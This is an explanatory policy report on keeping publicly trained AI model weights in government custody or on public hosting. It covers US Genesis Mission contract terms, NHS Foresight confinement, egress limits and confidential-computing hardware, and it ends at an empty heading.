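# Keeping publicly trained model weights in government custody or on public hosting

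## What would it mean for a government to keep the weights of a model trained on its computers?

Several governments lend computing power to researchers and companies that want to build AI models but cannot afford the computers. The valuable part of the resulting model is its weights, which are a file of numbers. Once the developer takes the weights away, the government has little control over what happens to them. One proposal is for the government to keep the weights, either by running the model on its own computers or by requiring the developer to deposit a copy with an agent, who must hand it over under agreed conditions. How much the government would gain depends largely on whether other copies exist.

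### Weights, training and public compute

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers used in those calculations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a network of simple units, in which each weight sets the strength of one connection between units. During training, software feeds the network huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. A second training run would produce somewhat different weights, so the only practical way to get an identical model is to copy the weights.

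The first and most computationally intensive stage of training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running one copy of the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference, takes far fewer chips, although a popular service may run many copies.

A government could not run a model from its weights alone. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units the model processes), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model. The paper is about research, but a government would need the same items. Without the tokenizer, for example, the weights would be nearly useless.

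Public compute is computing capacity that a government owns, operates or pays for and allocates to chosen users. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025) sorts existing schemes into general-purpose supercomputers, machines built for AI, networks of smaller regional facilities, and vouchers for commercial clouds. Weights trained on a state supercomputer are already on a government disk when training ends, but if the training used a voucher, the state would have to arrange a transfer from a private company's data centre.

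These schemes exist mainly because chips are expensive. Nagar and Eaves (2025) point out in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that universities lack the budgets to buy or rent chips in large numbers. They calculate that the main American pilot, the National AI Research Resource, offered the country's researchers the equivalent of only roughly 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips in total.

### Why an allocation loses its force

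A provider of computing time can set conditions and cut off customers who break them, but this threat works only while the customer still needs the computers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists restricting access for customers who do not comply among the ways compute providers could help regulators.

That need can end quickly. In a hypothetical case, a government lends a start-up 1,000 accelerators, the chips that do most AI calculation, for 90 days. That is 2.16 million accelerator-hours, worth $5.4 million at $2.50 an hour. The start-up trains a model with 400 billion parameters (here, the same as weights) and expects $16 million in gross profit from it over two years.

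The government's threat to end the loan is serious on day 45, because the start-up has a half-trained model that earns nothing and would have to find another $2.7 million of computing to finish it. By day 91 the model is finished, and the threat no longer matters unless the start-up is hoping for a second allocation. At two bytes per weight, a common storage format, the finished model takes up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on one disk and can be copied over a ten-gigabit connection in about eleven minutes. One or two servers with eight accelerators each can hold the model in memory and answer requests, and commercial clouds rent out such servers.

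The same property makes developers worry about theft. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for protecting models while they serve users, the weights pack months of engineering and millions of dollars of computing into a compact form that a competitor could run at negligible extra cost. A developer that trains its model in a public data centre can just as easily take the weights away and run them elsewhere.

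Heim and colleagues' list also includes refusing to deploy a model that breaks the rules. A provider that runs inference as well as training can therefore still refuse to deploy the model after day 90. Custody proposals are meant to give the state that same power, or at least a usable copy of the weights.

### Four arrangements

The weights could end up in four kinds of places. The table shows what each party could do in practice, which may be more than its contract allows.

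| Arrangement | Who can run the model | Who can copy it | Who can change it | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive custody with public hosting | The state; the developer and its customers, through the state's service | The state | The state; the developer, on the state's machines | The state |
| Deposit copy held by the state | The developer and the state | The developer and the state | Each can change its own copy | Each can withdraw only its own copy |
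| Escrow with a third party | The developer; after release, also the recipient | The developer; the agent, for safekeeping; after release, also the recipient | The developer; after release, also the recipient | The developer, until release; afterwards nobody can withdraw every copy |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Anyone | Anyone | Nobody |

Under exclusive custody, the start-up's customers would send their requests to a government data centre, which would run the model and return the answers. The start-up would never receive a copy of the weights. This arrangement has to be settled before training starts, because a training run saves intermediate versions of the model, and a late one may be nearly as good as the final one. The data centre would therefore need egress control (limits and checks on what data may leave) from the first day. The start-up could still improve its product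 if the state host let it fine-tune the model, or train it further for its own purposes, without giving it the weights. OpenAI offers its customers this service for GPT-5.

In one variant, the custodian holds a decryption key instead of the weights file. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes "model locking", which relies on chips that can encrypt the weights during training. Researchers can train and test the model, but it stays unusable outside authorised environments until an oversight body grants the key.

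A deposit copy is a much smaller burden on the developer. The start-up takes its model and sells it as it likes, while the government keeps a duplicate. The government can use its copy within the agreed terms, but the copy gives it no direct means of stopping the start-up's own service. Developers keep adjusting their models after launch, so a copy from day 90 may be well behind the product by the end of the first year unless the contract requires fresh deposits.

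Weight escrow places a copy of the weights with a third party, which releases it to the government only if an agreed event occurs, such as the developer's insolvency or a proven breach of its promises. Until then the government cannot run the model, so a developer that distrusts the government will prefer escrow to a direct deposit.

With open weights, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Switzerland has done this with Apertus, a language model that public universities trained on the Alps supercomputer at the national computing centre, CSCS (2026). Users can download it from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, or access it through the telecoms company Swisscom (2025). Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) describes a third route, a public-interest service that runs the model on 20 clusters in at least five countries. Apertus would therefore remain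 available even if CSCS shut down all its machines.

Publication is also the only arrangement that nobody can undo. Hugging Face can delete a listing, but NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, explained in 2024 that people who have already downloaded the weights can pass them on by other means. The French company Mistral released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a takedown request. NTIA added that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal demands have more effect. This matters for the invented start-up, because few home computers could run a 400-billion-parameter model.

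### Custody, ownership, licence and access

Custody means holding the file that contains the weights, and ownership means having the legal rights in it. A licence is the owner's permission to use the model, usually with limits. Access is the ability to send the model requests and get answers. A government or company often has some of these without the others, though people often assume they go together.

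OpenAI's arrangement with the American nuclear weapons laboratories shows that custody, ownership, permission to use a model and access to it can be separate. In August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3 model. The laboratory has custody of that copy, which the government holds through a private contractor, Triad National Security, that manages Los Alamos for the Department of Energy. The announcement describes a partnership and mentions no sale, and OpenAI continued to offer o3 to its other customers. Permission to use the copy comes from the agreement between OpenAI and the laboratory, and access is limited to a defined group. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories* names researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Because the government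 hosts the model without exclusive custody, it could close its own service without affecting OpenAI's.

A licence can restrict how a government uses a model it already has access to. According to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, Anthropic's contract terms barred federal agencies from using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When the company refused to loosen those terms in February 2026, President Trump ordered the agencies to stop using the models. If the government had held the weights, the contract's wording would have been the same, but the terms would have been easier to breach and Anthropic would have found a breach harder to detect.

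A government can also test a model without holding a readable copy of its weights. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which the UK's AI Safety Institute tested an Anthropic model on biology questions. The non-profit OpenMined placed the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a protected area of a processor that keeps data and code sealed from the machine's operator. The institute got its results in under two hours of running time without seeing the weights, and Anthropic did not see the questions. The set-up would need further work to handle the largest models, but for a government that only wants to check a model's behaviour, it is a much lighter demand than custody.

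### What custody might be for

The most ambitious aim is to enforce promises the start-up might have made, such as keeping certain safety filters on or serving universities cheaply. A government that hosts the only copy of the weights can check the settings and stop the service if the start-up breaks a promise.

A government may not need the weights for that, however. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) notes that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide. The government later eased the block. It never held the weights, but it had legal authority over the company that did. Custody adds most where a state lacks such authority, or where the developer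 could move the model beyond its reach. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but calls for a transparent process set out in statute and argues that the company did not receive one. The same objection would apply to a state host.

A second aim is continuity, since hospitals or ministries that depend on the model may want to keep it running if the start-up goes bankrupt or drops the product. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that governments need models that vendors cannot withdraw through their policies, and describes the demand for "irrevocable government use rights" in emerging American procurement rules as a step in that direction. It proposes open weights as the solution. A deposit copy with a lasting right of use would meet the same need for the state,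 while escrow would meet it only in the events listed in the contract.

Governments may also want a return on public money. In the invented case, the state contributes $5.4 million of computing to a product with an expected gross profit of $16 million. Davies and Vipra warn that private firms may capture the value of public compute, and recommend that governments explore setting conditions for its users. Custody could be one such condition, if it came with a right to use the model or to charge for hosting it. A fee or a share of revenue would bring in money without the government having to keep the weights.

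The last aim is to keep the weights from being stolen or transferred abroad. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a rival state with stolen weights could erase years of technological advantage, and that a thief could remove a model's safeguards and redistribute the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, though it cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Moving the only copy to a government machine helps if that machine is better guarded than the developer's.

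Keeping the weights in the country does less to keep the model's abilities there. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* notes that the weights of hosted American models typically stay in the country, while customers abroad use the models every day. Those customers can also copy much of a model's ability without access to its weights by training a new model on its answers, a technique called distillation.

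The number of copies a government wants depends on which of these aims it has. A government worried that the start-up will go bankrupt wants a second copy stored safely elsewhere, while one worried about espionage has reason to want a single copy under guard. If it mainly wants the public to benefit, it may prefer to publish the weights and give up control of them.

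## What do public compute programmes now require of the models they help to train?

The US Department of Energy requires teams in its Genesis Mission, a programme that uses AI to speed up science, to make their finished models available on a shared research platform, but the teams may keep copies. NHS England has set stricter terms for Foresight, a medical prediction model. It requires the model to stay in the secure computing environment where researchers trained it. A newer Department of Energy initiative aims to publish weights for anyone to download.

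### Who accepts the Genesis terms

The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025. The department's 17 national laboratories have large scientific datasets and some of the country's most powerful supercomputers. Its call for proposals, *The Genesis Mission* (2026), offers $293.76 million in awards of $500,000 to $16 million. In October 2026 the department added twelve large awards totalling $159 million, according to its *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), and the first year's cohort reached 297 projects. The winners include Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which will build a detailed computer simulation of its fusion device, and a team led by the University of Washington that will develop AI tools for designing enzymes. Both projects are much narrower than a general-purpose language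 model.

The contract terms appear in the Department of Energy's *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), templates that the department posted on July 2, 2026. Each team signs a funding agreement with the department, and its members sign a project agreement with one another. For teams that include a national laboratory, the department supplies a standard data use agreement, which settles who owns the weights and who may use them. Many clauses are optional or have blanks, and the department listed a revised set of templates on July 20, so signed contracts may differ from the July 2 text.

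These terms apply to funded collaborations. The data use agreement leaves computing time to each laboratory's own policies, user rules and security controls. The department also wrote Genesis terms into its contract with the operator of Fermilab, a physics laboratory near Chicago, but Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract* (2026) applies them only to work under this funding call. The terms would not bind a company that receives only supercomputer time, like the start-up in the earlier example.

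### Supplying the finished model

The department's templates define an "AI Artifact" as any dataset, code, model, prompt, output or documentation that a project creates, uses or improves, and they count a model's architecture, parameters and weights as part of the model. The definition leaves open what the developer must hand over, which the department and the team negotiate when they fill in the project's milestones. A careful official would list the tokenizer and the software for running the model as well as the weights.

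One milestone, for creating the model, requires the developer to provide it to the scientific community through the American Science Cloud, a research computing platform. The developer must also describe how it will deploy the model to support work on new energy technologies. Under one version of the funding agreement, the department pays for this milestone only after accepting the work, so a developer that withheld its model would lose the payment.

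The developer could still give up the payment instead of delivering the model. Under the same version, either side can end the agreement without cause on 30 days' notice. A company with $2 million still to collect might realise that its half-finished model could earn $20 million, and leave before delivery. The funding agreement gives the government a licence to the data that the developer has delivered, which would help little if the weights were still on the company's servers.

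Before the department accepts a model, the developer must also sign a certificate about its rights. The certificate confirms that the developer has:

- reviewed every dataset, software library and earlier model that went into the new one;
- enough rights in all of them to allow deployment on the American Science Cloud;
- no reason to think that this deployment would infringe anyone's intellectual property;
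- kept its licensing records for the department to inspect.

The version of the agreement that reimburses costs is stricter because the developer vouches for its rights without the qualifier "to the best of its knowledge".

The certificate matters most when a team starts from an existing model. For example, a company might license a general model from another firm and fine-tune it on fusion data. If the licence forbids hosting by third parties, the company cannot honestly sign the certificate.

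If a company starts from its own existing model, the data use agreement lets the other team members use that model only for project work, and any later use needs a separate licence. The fine-tuned weights are an altered version of the original ones, so running the new model on the American Science Cloud would in effect mean running the old one too. The company and the laboratory would have to agree a longer licence for the original model before the company could safely sign the certificate.

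### What the law requires

The duty to supply the model comes from section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, which Congress passed in July 2025. The section appears as a note to the U.S. Code's *Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program* (2021). It directs the Department of Energy to prepare its laboratories' scientific data for AI and to start work on "self-improving" models that use the data. These models "shall be provided to the scientific community through the American science cloud". Congress appropriated $150 million for the work.

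This duty applies to models built with the department's data, whoever owns the computers used to train them. The law does not mention weights or require the developer to give up its own copy. The call for proposals is also less strict than the contract templates, since under it successful models "may be integrated" into the platform.

The law also does not require the government to host the models on its own machines. It defines the American Science Cloud as a system of government, academic and private infrastructure. *DOE Announces a New Funding Opportunity Under the Genesis Mission* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) reports that the department announced $320 million for the platform and related AI work. National laboratory staff lead the project. The American Science Cloud's *AmSC January Webinar Part2 Slides* list Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft on its industry council, and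 also list a team for connecting commercial clouds. A Genesis model could therefore run in a private data centre and still meet the legal requirement, but this would count as public hosting only if the government operated the machines.

### Who owns the weights and who may deploy them

Under the Department of Energy data use agreement, each party owns whatever it develops alone, and the parties share ownership of whatever they develop together. For fine-tuned models, the team chooses among three rules:

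- The party that developed the weights owns them, subject to any licence on the original model.
- The company and the laboratory own the weights jointly.
- The laboratory owns the architecture and training code, while the company owns the weights for the particular task. Each lets the other use its part for government purposes and for the project.

None of these rules makes the government the owner of the weights just because it paid. A laboratory can own weights only if it helped to develop them. The government does, however, receive a permanent, royalty-free copyright licence to copy, adapt and distribute what the project produces, subject to the confidentiality rules.

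The patent terms are tougher. Developers promise to manufacture products based on a funded invention mainly in the United States. If a developer breaks that promise, the department can take ownership of the project's inventions without paying for them. This power could cover a patented training method, but it would not normally cover the weights, which the agreements treat as data.

The team also chooses who will deploy the model, and this choice affects the company's business more than ownership does. If the company is chosen, it receives a permanent licence to copy, adapt and distribute the model for deployment in the United States. The department and the laboratory keep their own permanent licences, which include the right to modify the model. For two years after the agreement ends, they may share unpublished weights outside the government only with contractors who have signed confidentiality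 agreements.

If the laboratory is to deploy the model, the department and the laboratory's operator receive the deployment licence. The company may still use and modify the weights, but it may share them only with its own contractors, under confidentiality agreements. The template sets no end date for this restriction, although the laboratory's equivalent restriction ends after two years when the company deploys the model. A company could therefore own the weights outright and still be unable to give them to a customer. It is less clear whether the company could sell answers from the model without handing over the weights, so a company that plans to do this should have that right written into the contract.

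Under both versions, if a model could help someone design a pathogen or attack critical infrastructure, the parties must test it for dangerous behaviour before releasing it or letting outsiders use it. They may restrict access to a high-risk model or decline to publish it. They must also keep training logs and records of model versions, including the settings and random seeds that would let others reproduce the results.

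### How long the weights stay confidential

The funding agreement comes with either an "open" or a "proprietary" appendix on data rights. Under the open appendix, the government has unlimited rights in everything the developer delivers. It can use the weights for any purpose, change them, give them to another company or publish them.

Under the proprietary appendix, the developer can mark its weights as protected data. The government may then use them internally and share them in confidence with its contractors and laboratories, but it may not publish them. Outside scientists could still use the model through the American Science Cloud, provided that the platform returned answers without letting them download the weights. The department decides how long the protection lasts, and the data use agreement sets the period at five years from the date the developer first produced the data. After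 that, the government has the same unlimited rights as under the open appendix.

The two-year restriction on sharing by the department and the laboratory fits poorly with this five-year confidentiality period. Suppose a company produces its final weights on the last day of the agreement and deploys the model itself. The proprietary appendix would keep the weights confidential for five years, but the department's promise not to distribute them would end after two. The data use agreement allows the deployment licence to override confidentiality markings, so the department could argue that it was free to share the weights from the third year, and the company could cite the appendix in its funding agreement in response. The parties could settle the question more easily before signing.

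The developer can also lose the protection early if it breaks the rules on foreign access. The department may then remove the confidentiality markings at its discretion and could, for example, give the weights to an American competitor. This resembles a release condition in an escrow agreement, except that the government already has the copy and itself decides whether the developer has broken the rules.

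### Foreign customers and insolvency

Two restrictions limit what the developer may do abroad. The first permanently bars it from giving unpublished project data, or rights in that data, to organisations owned or controlled by "countries of concern" unless the department approves. The list includes China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus, and the department can add others. The second, which the department calls "U.S. First Deployment", extends the bar to foreign-controlled organisations from all other countries for two years after the agreement ends.

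Both restrictions exempt a free licence to the general public. The developer could not sell its weights to a French laboratory in the first year without permission, but it could publish them for anyone, including that laboratory, if its other obligations allowed. The exemption makes sense if the department mainly wants to stop one foreign buyer from getting an exclusive advantage from publicly funded work, but much less sense if the aim is to prevent foreign access to a capable model.

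The agreements also leave some doubt about hosted models. A French customer who sends questions to a server in the United States never receives the weights but does benefit from the model. The rule covers "access" to unpublished data as well as transfers of it, so a developer with foreign customers would want to know whether the department counts this use as access.

The insolvency clause, titled "Immediate Access Termination", ends rights only if the department decides that a developer's financial trouble has created an "unmanageable risk" of the weights or other project material reaching a country of concern. The developer must then secure the material and stop it from spreading further. The clause would probably not apply to an insolvent company whose weights were about to go to another American firm.

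The clause does not transfer the weights to the government either. A developer must warn the department if bankruptcy is likely, and the department may end the funding agreement if the developer goes bankrupt. If the government already has a working copy on the American Science Cloud by then, scientists could continue to use the model. If the developer failed before delivering the model, the department would have an unfinished project and perhaps no weights. To protect against that, a government would need the developer to deposit intermediate versions during training.

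### A deposit copy with a licence

The Genesis terms therefore require a deposit copy and a licence to use it, but not exclusive custody. A model must end up on the American Science Cloud, but the developer does not have to train it on a government machine or delete its own copy afterwards. The developer can keep running the weights for its own purposes even when the laboratory deploys the model.

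This suits Congress's aim of giving scientists access to models built with public data. The platform's operators can keep a model available after its developer loses interest. But the department would have to rely on the contract or the law to stop the developer's own service.

The milestones end when the project closes, and the template includes no schedule for depositing later versions. An ageing copy of a model that simulates a fusion device may still be good enough, and a laboratory could use the saved training records to help update it.

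### Foresight and the NHS Secure Data Environment

Foresight is a much clearer case of confinement. The model treats a person's medical history as a sequence of events and predicts what will happen next, much as a language model predicts the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on records covering about 57 million people in England, with identifying details removed. The records contain more than 10 billion events, such as hospital admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023.

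The researchers developed Foresight in NHS England's Secure Data Environment, a controlled system for analysing health records. The data and the trained model must stay there, so the universities that developed Foresight have no copy of it on their own computers. Only approved researchers can use the data, and no outputs may leave without oversight.

NHS England applied these rules mainly to protect patients. Removing names does not remove all the risk, because a model can memorise parts of its training data. Someone with their own copy of the weights could query the model without limit or monitoring, and might recover details about real people. Releasing the weights could therefore undermine the restrictions on the records themselves.

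Rules about copying matter more for custody than who owns the computers. AWS and Databricks, a data and AI company, supplied the computing power for Foresight, but the weights are under public control, and NHS England says neither company can see the data, the model or its outputs. A Genesis developer, by contrast, can train a model on a government supercomputer and leave with its own copy of the weights.

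The researchers want to test Foresight in other nations to find out whether its predictions hold up there. If the model cannot leave, they would have to either bring foreign health records into an English system, which other countries might refuse, or persuade NHS England to make an exception.

The project is also "currently paused", according to an NHS England page on Foresight last edited on July 14, 2025. The page gives no reason, and a copy of it from July 2026 still carried the notice. The researchers cannot continue elsewhere in the meantime because the only copy of the model is inside the environment. A Genesis developer whose project stopped after delivery would still have its model's weights.

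Foresight is a weak precedent for a commercial model, however. Its developers are university researchers who had a strong reason to accept the conditions, because they had no other way to get the NHS records they needed. They also have no paying customers, whereas a business that answers millions of requests a day could not wait for someone to check each output before release.

### Publishing the weights

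The Department of Energy has taken almost the opposite approach in another part of the Genesis Mission. In August 2026 it launched an initiative to produce open-weight models for science (Department of Energy, 2026). The first is to be Genesis-Science-1, developed in partnership with Arcee, an American company that already specialises in open-weight models. Arcee's largest model has 400 billion parameters, as many as the invented start-up's, so a developer whose business does not depend on secrecy can publish a model of that size.

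The initiative asks outside universities, companies and laboratories to contribute scientific text, code, training examples and tests for the models. Firms can also offer spare computing capacity. The Department of Energy (2026) says on its application site that reviewers will check the material's scientific value and the contributor's rights in it. The rights check matters because the department cannot recall a published model if someone later objects to the data in it. Contributors who pass the review receive early access for evaluation and a credit in the technical report.

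Teams in the funded Genesis projects can also choose to publish their models. One version of the bridge agreement, the short contract between a company and a national laboratory, commits both sides to release the finished model under an open-source licence, including its weights, architecture and source code. Even teams on proprietary terms must submit a plan for sharing their data and models and justify any departure from standard open-source licensing.

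Publication serves the department's aim of wide scientific access better than a deposit does, because researchers can run and adapt the model without asking a host for permission. Switzerland also chose publication for Apertus.

### How the terms compare

| Terms | Where the model must go | What the developer keeps | Who else can get the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis, proprietary terms, company deploys | American Science Cloud | Its own copy, with a licence to deploy it in the US | Government, laboratories and contractors at first; possibly others after two to five years |
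| Genesis, proprietary terms, laboratory deploys | American Science Cloud | Its own copy, which it may use but not distribute | Government, laboratories and contractors at first; possibly others once protection ends |
| Genesis, open bridge agreement | American Science Cloud and public release | Its own copy | Anyone |
| Genesis open models | Public release | Its own copy | Anyone |
| NHS Foresight | Secure Data Environment | No outside copy | Nobody outside the environment |

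Neither the Genesis Mission nor Foresight puts a commercial general-purpose model in exclusive custody. Genesis is open to commercial developers but lets them keep their weights, and Foresight is a specialised research model with no customers. Some other countries may set stricter terms for public computing. A government that wanted exclusive custody of the start-up's model could adopt the NHS rule that the weights never leave custody, but it would also have to give paying customers daily access from outside.

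## How can a model be kept on public hosting once it is trained?

To keep the start-up's model on public hosting, the government would have to control every copy of the weights from the first day of training. It would then have to run a commercial service on its own machines for as long as the model had customers. While a model answers requests, chips on sale in 2026 can hide its weights from the people who operate the machines, but chips that would lock the weights during training are still a proposal. Two years of hosting would use more computing than the training run.

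### Where copies arise

During training, each of the 1,000 accelerators holds a piece of the weights in its memory. Some accelerators will fail over 90 days, so the training software regularly saves its progress to disk. Each saved state, called a checkpoint, contains the weights and usually other data the software needs to resume. With common training methods, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per weight, or 5.6 terabytes for the start-up's model. Saving every three hours would produce 720 checkpoints over the run. The software would normally delete most of them, but the host would have to protect each one for as long as it existed.

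Storage systems make further copies automatically. A computing centre may duplicate files across several disks, take nightly snapshots and send backups to tape or another building. A host that wants to know where the weights are has to keep checkpoints out of the general backups, or encrypt the backups and keep a list of them. It also has to destroy broken disks on site instead of returning them to the manufacturer.

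During training, the developer's staff load checkpoints onto other machines to measure progress. Outside testers may also want to look for dangerous abilities. The host can let both groups send questions to a copy of the model on its own machines, so that neither needs the weights.

After training, engineers often prepare a compressed version of the model that runs faster, and they usually keep the original. Each later fine-tuned version usually adds another full set of weights, but some fine-tuning methods produce only an adapter, a small file of adjustments. An adapter does nothing without the original weights, so the host could safely let the start-up download its adapters.

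Daily use creates the most copies. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured 183 gigabytes of usable memory on Nvidia's B200 accelerator. A server with eight of them has 1,464 gigabytes, enough for one copy of the start-up's model and the data it is processing. A service with 200 accelerators would therefore have 25 copies in memory and perhaps another 25 on the servers' own disks.

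### Why confinement must begin before training

If the government decides on day 91 that it wants the only copy, it can ask the start-up to delete its files, inspect the start-up's disks and demand a signed statement. These steps might turn up a copy, but they could never prove that none exists, because copying a file leaves no mark on the original and the duplicate could be on a disk the inspectors don't know about.

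A host that meters outgoing data from the first day of training may be able to show that no full copy of the model left over the network, which no later inspection could establish. For example, if the meter recorded only 40 gigabytes leaving the data centre during the whole run, a full copy of an 800-gigabyte model can't have left that way. The host would still need physical controls on disks.

If the training software encrypts each checkpoint when saving it, the host would have to account for only a few keys instead of hundreds of large files. A forgotten backup would be useless without its key. Encryption that starts partway through the run doesn't protect earlier copies.

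Before the loan began, the start-up would have to agree that its engineers would bring in code and data, work through a remote connection, and take out charts and logs but not checkpoints. If the start-up began with a model it already owned or with open weights, the original would still exist elsewhere, so the government could confine only what the new training added.

### Limiting what leaves

Egress control takes advantage of the fact that weights are much larger than most other things that need to leave a data centre. The start-up's 800 gigabytes are 6,400 gigabits, so the transfer time depends on the speed of the outgoing connection:

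| Version of the model | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 10 megabits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per weight | 800 GB | About 11 minutes | About 7.4 days |
| Compressed to four bits per weight | 200 GB | Under 3 minutes | About 1.9 days |

A slow connection gives the host's staff time to notice a transfer and stop it. The speed limit has to be low enough to protect the compressed model too. At 10 megabits a second, someone could finish copying that version before an alarm that takes three days to reach staff. During training, the host can also cap the total amount of data sent out. Charts, logs and code might need 50 gigabytes over 90 days, well below the size of even the compressed model.

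Anthropic adopted this kind of limit in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Crouse (2025) reported in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* that the company had restricted outbound traffic to stop anyone from stealing the complete weights. In its announcement, as quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering, Anthropic said it expected the limits eventually to become low enough that stealing the weights before being detected would be very difficult, even from badly compromised systems. Anthropic's report on the safeguards also lists two-party authorization, which prevents an employee from carrying out a sensitive action alone. A public host could apply the same rule to any export from the storage that holds the weights.

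Limits on outgoing data are harder to set once the model has customers. In one test by Asad and Grunseid, eight B200s running a 229-billion-parameter model produced about 5,700 tokens (fragments of words) a second. At that speed, 25 servers would produce about 143,000 tokens a second, or 4.6 megabits a second at roughly four bytes of text per token. The start-up's written answers might therefore fit within a limit of 10 megabits a second, although images would not. But about every 16 days, the service would send out as much data as the model's weights contain. A cap on the total data sent would no longer work, and the host would also have to control which software can send data out.

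The answers themselves always leave, so egress control does nothing to prevent distillation.

### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or a network, but the computer has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An administrator with enough control over the machine could then read them. A trusted execution environment, the general name for the kind of secure enclave in the UK institute's test, protects the weights during the calculation too. The system that Asad and Grunseid tested protects an Intel processor's memory and Nvidia accelerators running in a matching protected mode, and its hardware encrypts the data that travels between them.

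Attestation lets someone check remotely that this protection is on. When the software starts, the hardware takes a kind of fingerprint of it, called a measurement, and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. If anyone has altered the software, the fingerprint will not match the expected one.

The host can make the weights depend on this check. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes how the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the security company OPAQUE, does so:

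1. The serving software starts in its protected area and asks a key broker, a separate program that guards the decryption key, for a single-use challenge.
2. The hardware signs a report that ties this challenge to the software's fingerprint and to a temporary key for this launch.
3. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, and confirms that the report is recent.
4. If everything matches the agreed conditions, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only this launch can open. Otherwise it sends nothing.

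Whoever controls the broker has most of the power over the model. If the start-up ran it, the start-up could withhold the key and make the government's stored file useless. If the government ran it alone, officials could approve software that read out the weights, and only the contract would protect the start-up. A fairer arrangement would require both parties to approve each version of the serving software, perhaps by splitting the key between them.

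The standard is still a developer preview. OPAQUE ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration uses made-up hardware evidence, and its 91 tests check only the logic of the code. The method also depends on the signing keys inside the chips staying secret, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. Such attacks are a bigger concern when the party the start-up wants protection from houses the machines.

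*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways of governing models in use and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. A trusted execution environment would therefore protect well against a curious administrator but much less well against a determined government.

### What today's hardware can do

The protected hardware is already on the market. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) notes that Google Cloud documents protected virtual machines with H100s, an older generation of accelerator. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes Confidential Bare Metal, which Nvidia launched on October 21, 2026. This option lets leading model developers run sensitive work on someone else's dedicated servers while protecting the model and its data. A government that hosts a company's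 model needs much the same protection.

Big AI services have been slower to use the hardware. Ansari reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026 and found that none of their model services let customers verify that an answer came from a protected environment. Ansari rated the technique "near-term", meaning it needs two or three years of integration work.

Protection slows the service by an amount that depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, measured a loss of 1–3% with well-tuned software and 30–40% with standard software. The loss was greater for short answers. With eight accelerators, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and about 1% for answers of 2,048. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found losses of 13–27% on Nvidia's newer B300 before they changed the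 software. They traced the slowdown to the link between the processor and the accelerator, since the accelerator's own calculations ran at almost full speed. Both papers report that most of the slowdown is avoidable, though both come from companies with an interest in this technology.

Yin and Wang also found a gap in attestation. When several accelerators work together through Nvidia's switches, the customer can verify the processor and the accelerators but not the software that manages the switches. This gap would affect the start-up's model, which needs several accelerators at once.

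Trusted execution environments are harder to use for training than for serving. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 10–13% when they trained in the protected mode on one eight-accelerator server. At 13%, a 90-day run would take almost 102 days and cost about $700,000 more. But the start-up's run needs 125 such servers, and the protected mode blocks the direct transfers between accelerators in different servers that make large runs fast. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much time this would add. A government that began the loan today would probably have to confine the training run with egress control, encrypted storage and restricted access, and use trusted execution environments for serving.

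Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, reduces this problem. Nvidia says Vera Rubin has the first trusted execution environment to cover a whole rack of 72 accelerators. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch* also describes encryption across the fast connections between the platform's chips. The start-up's training run would still need 14 racks, so the traffic between racks would need protection too.

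### Model locking

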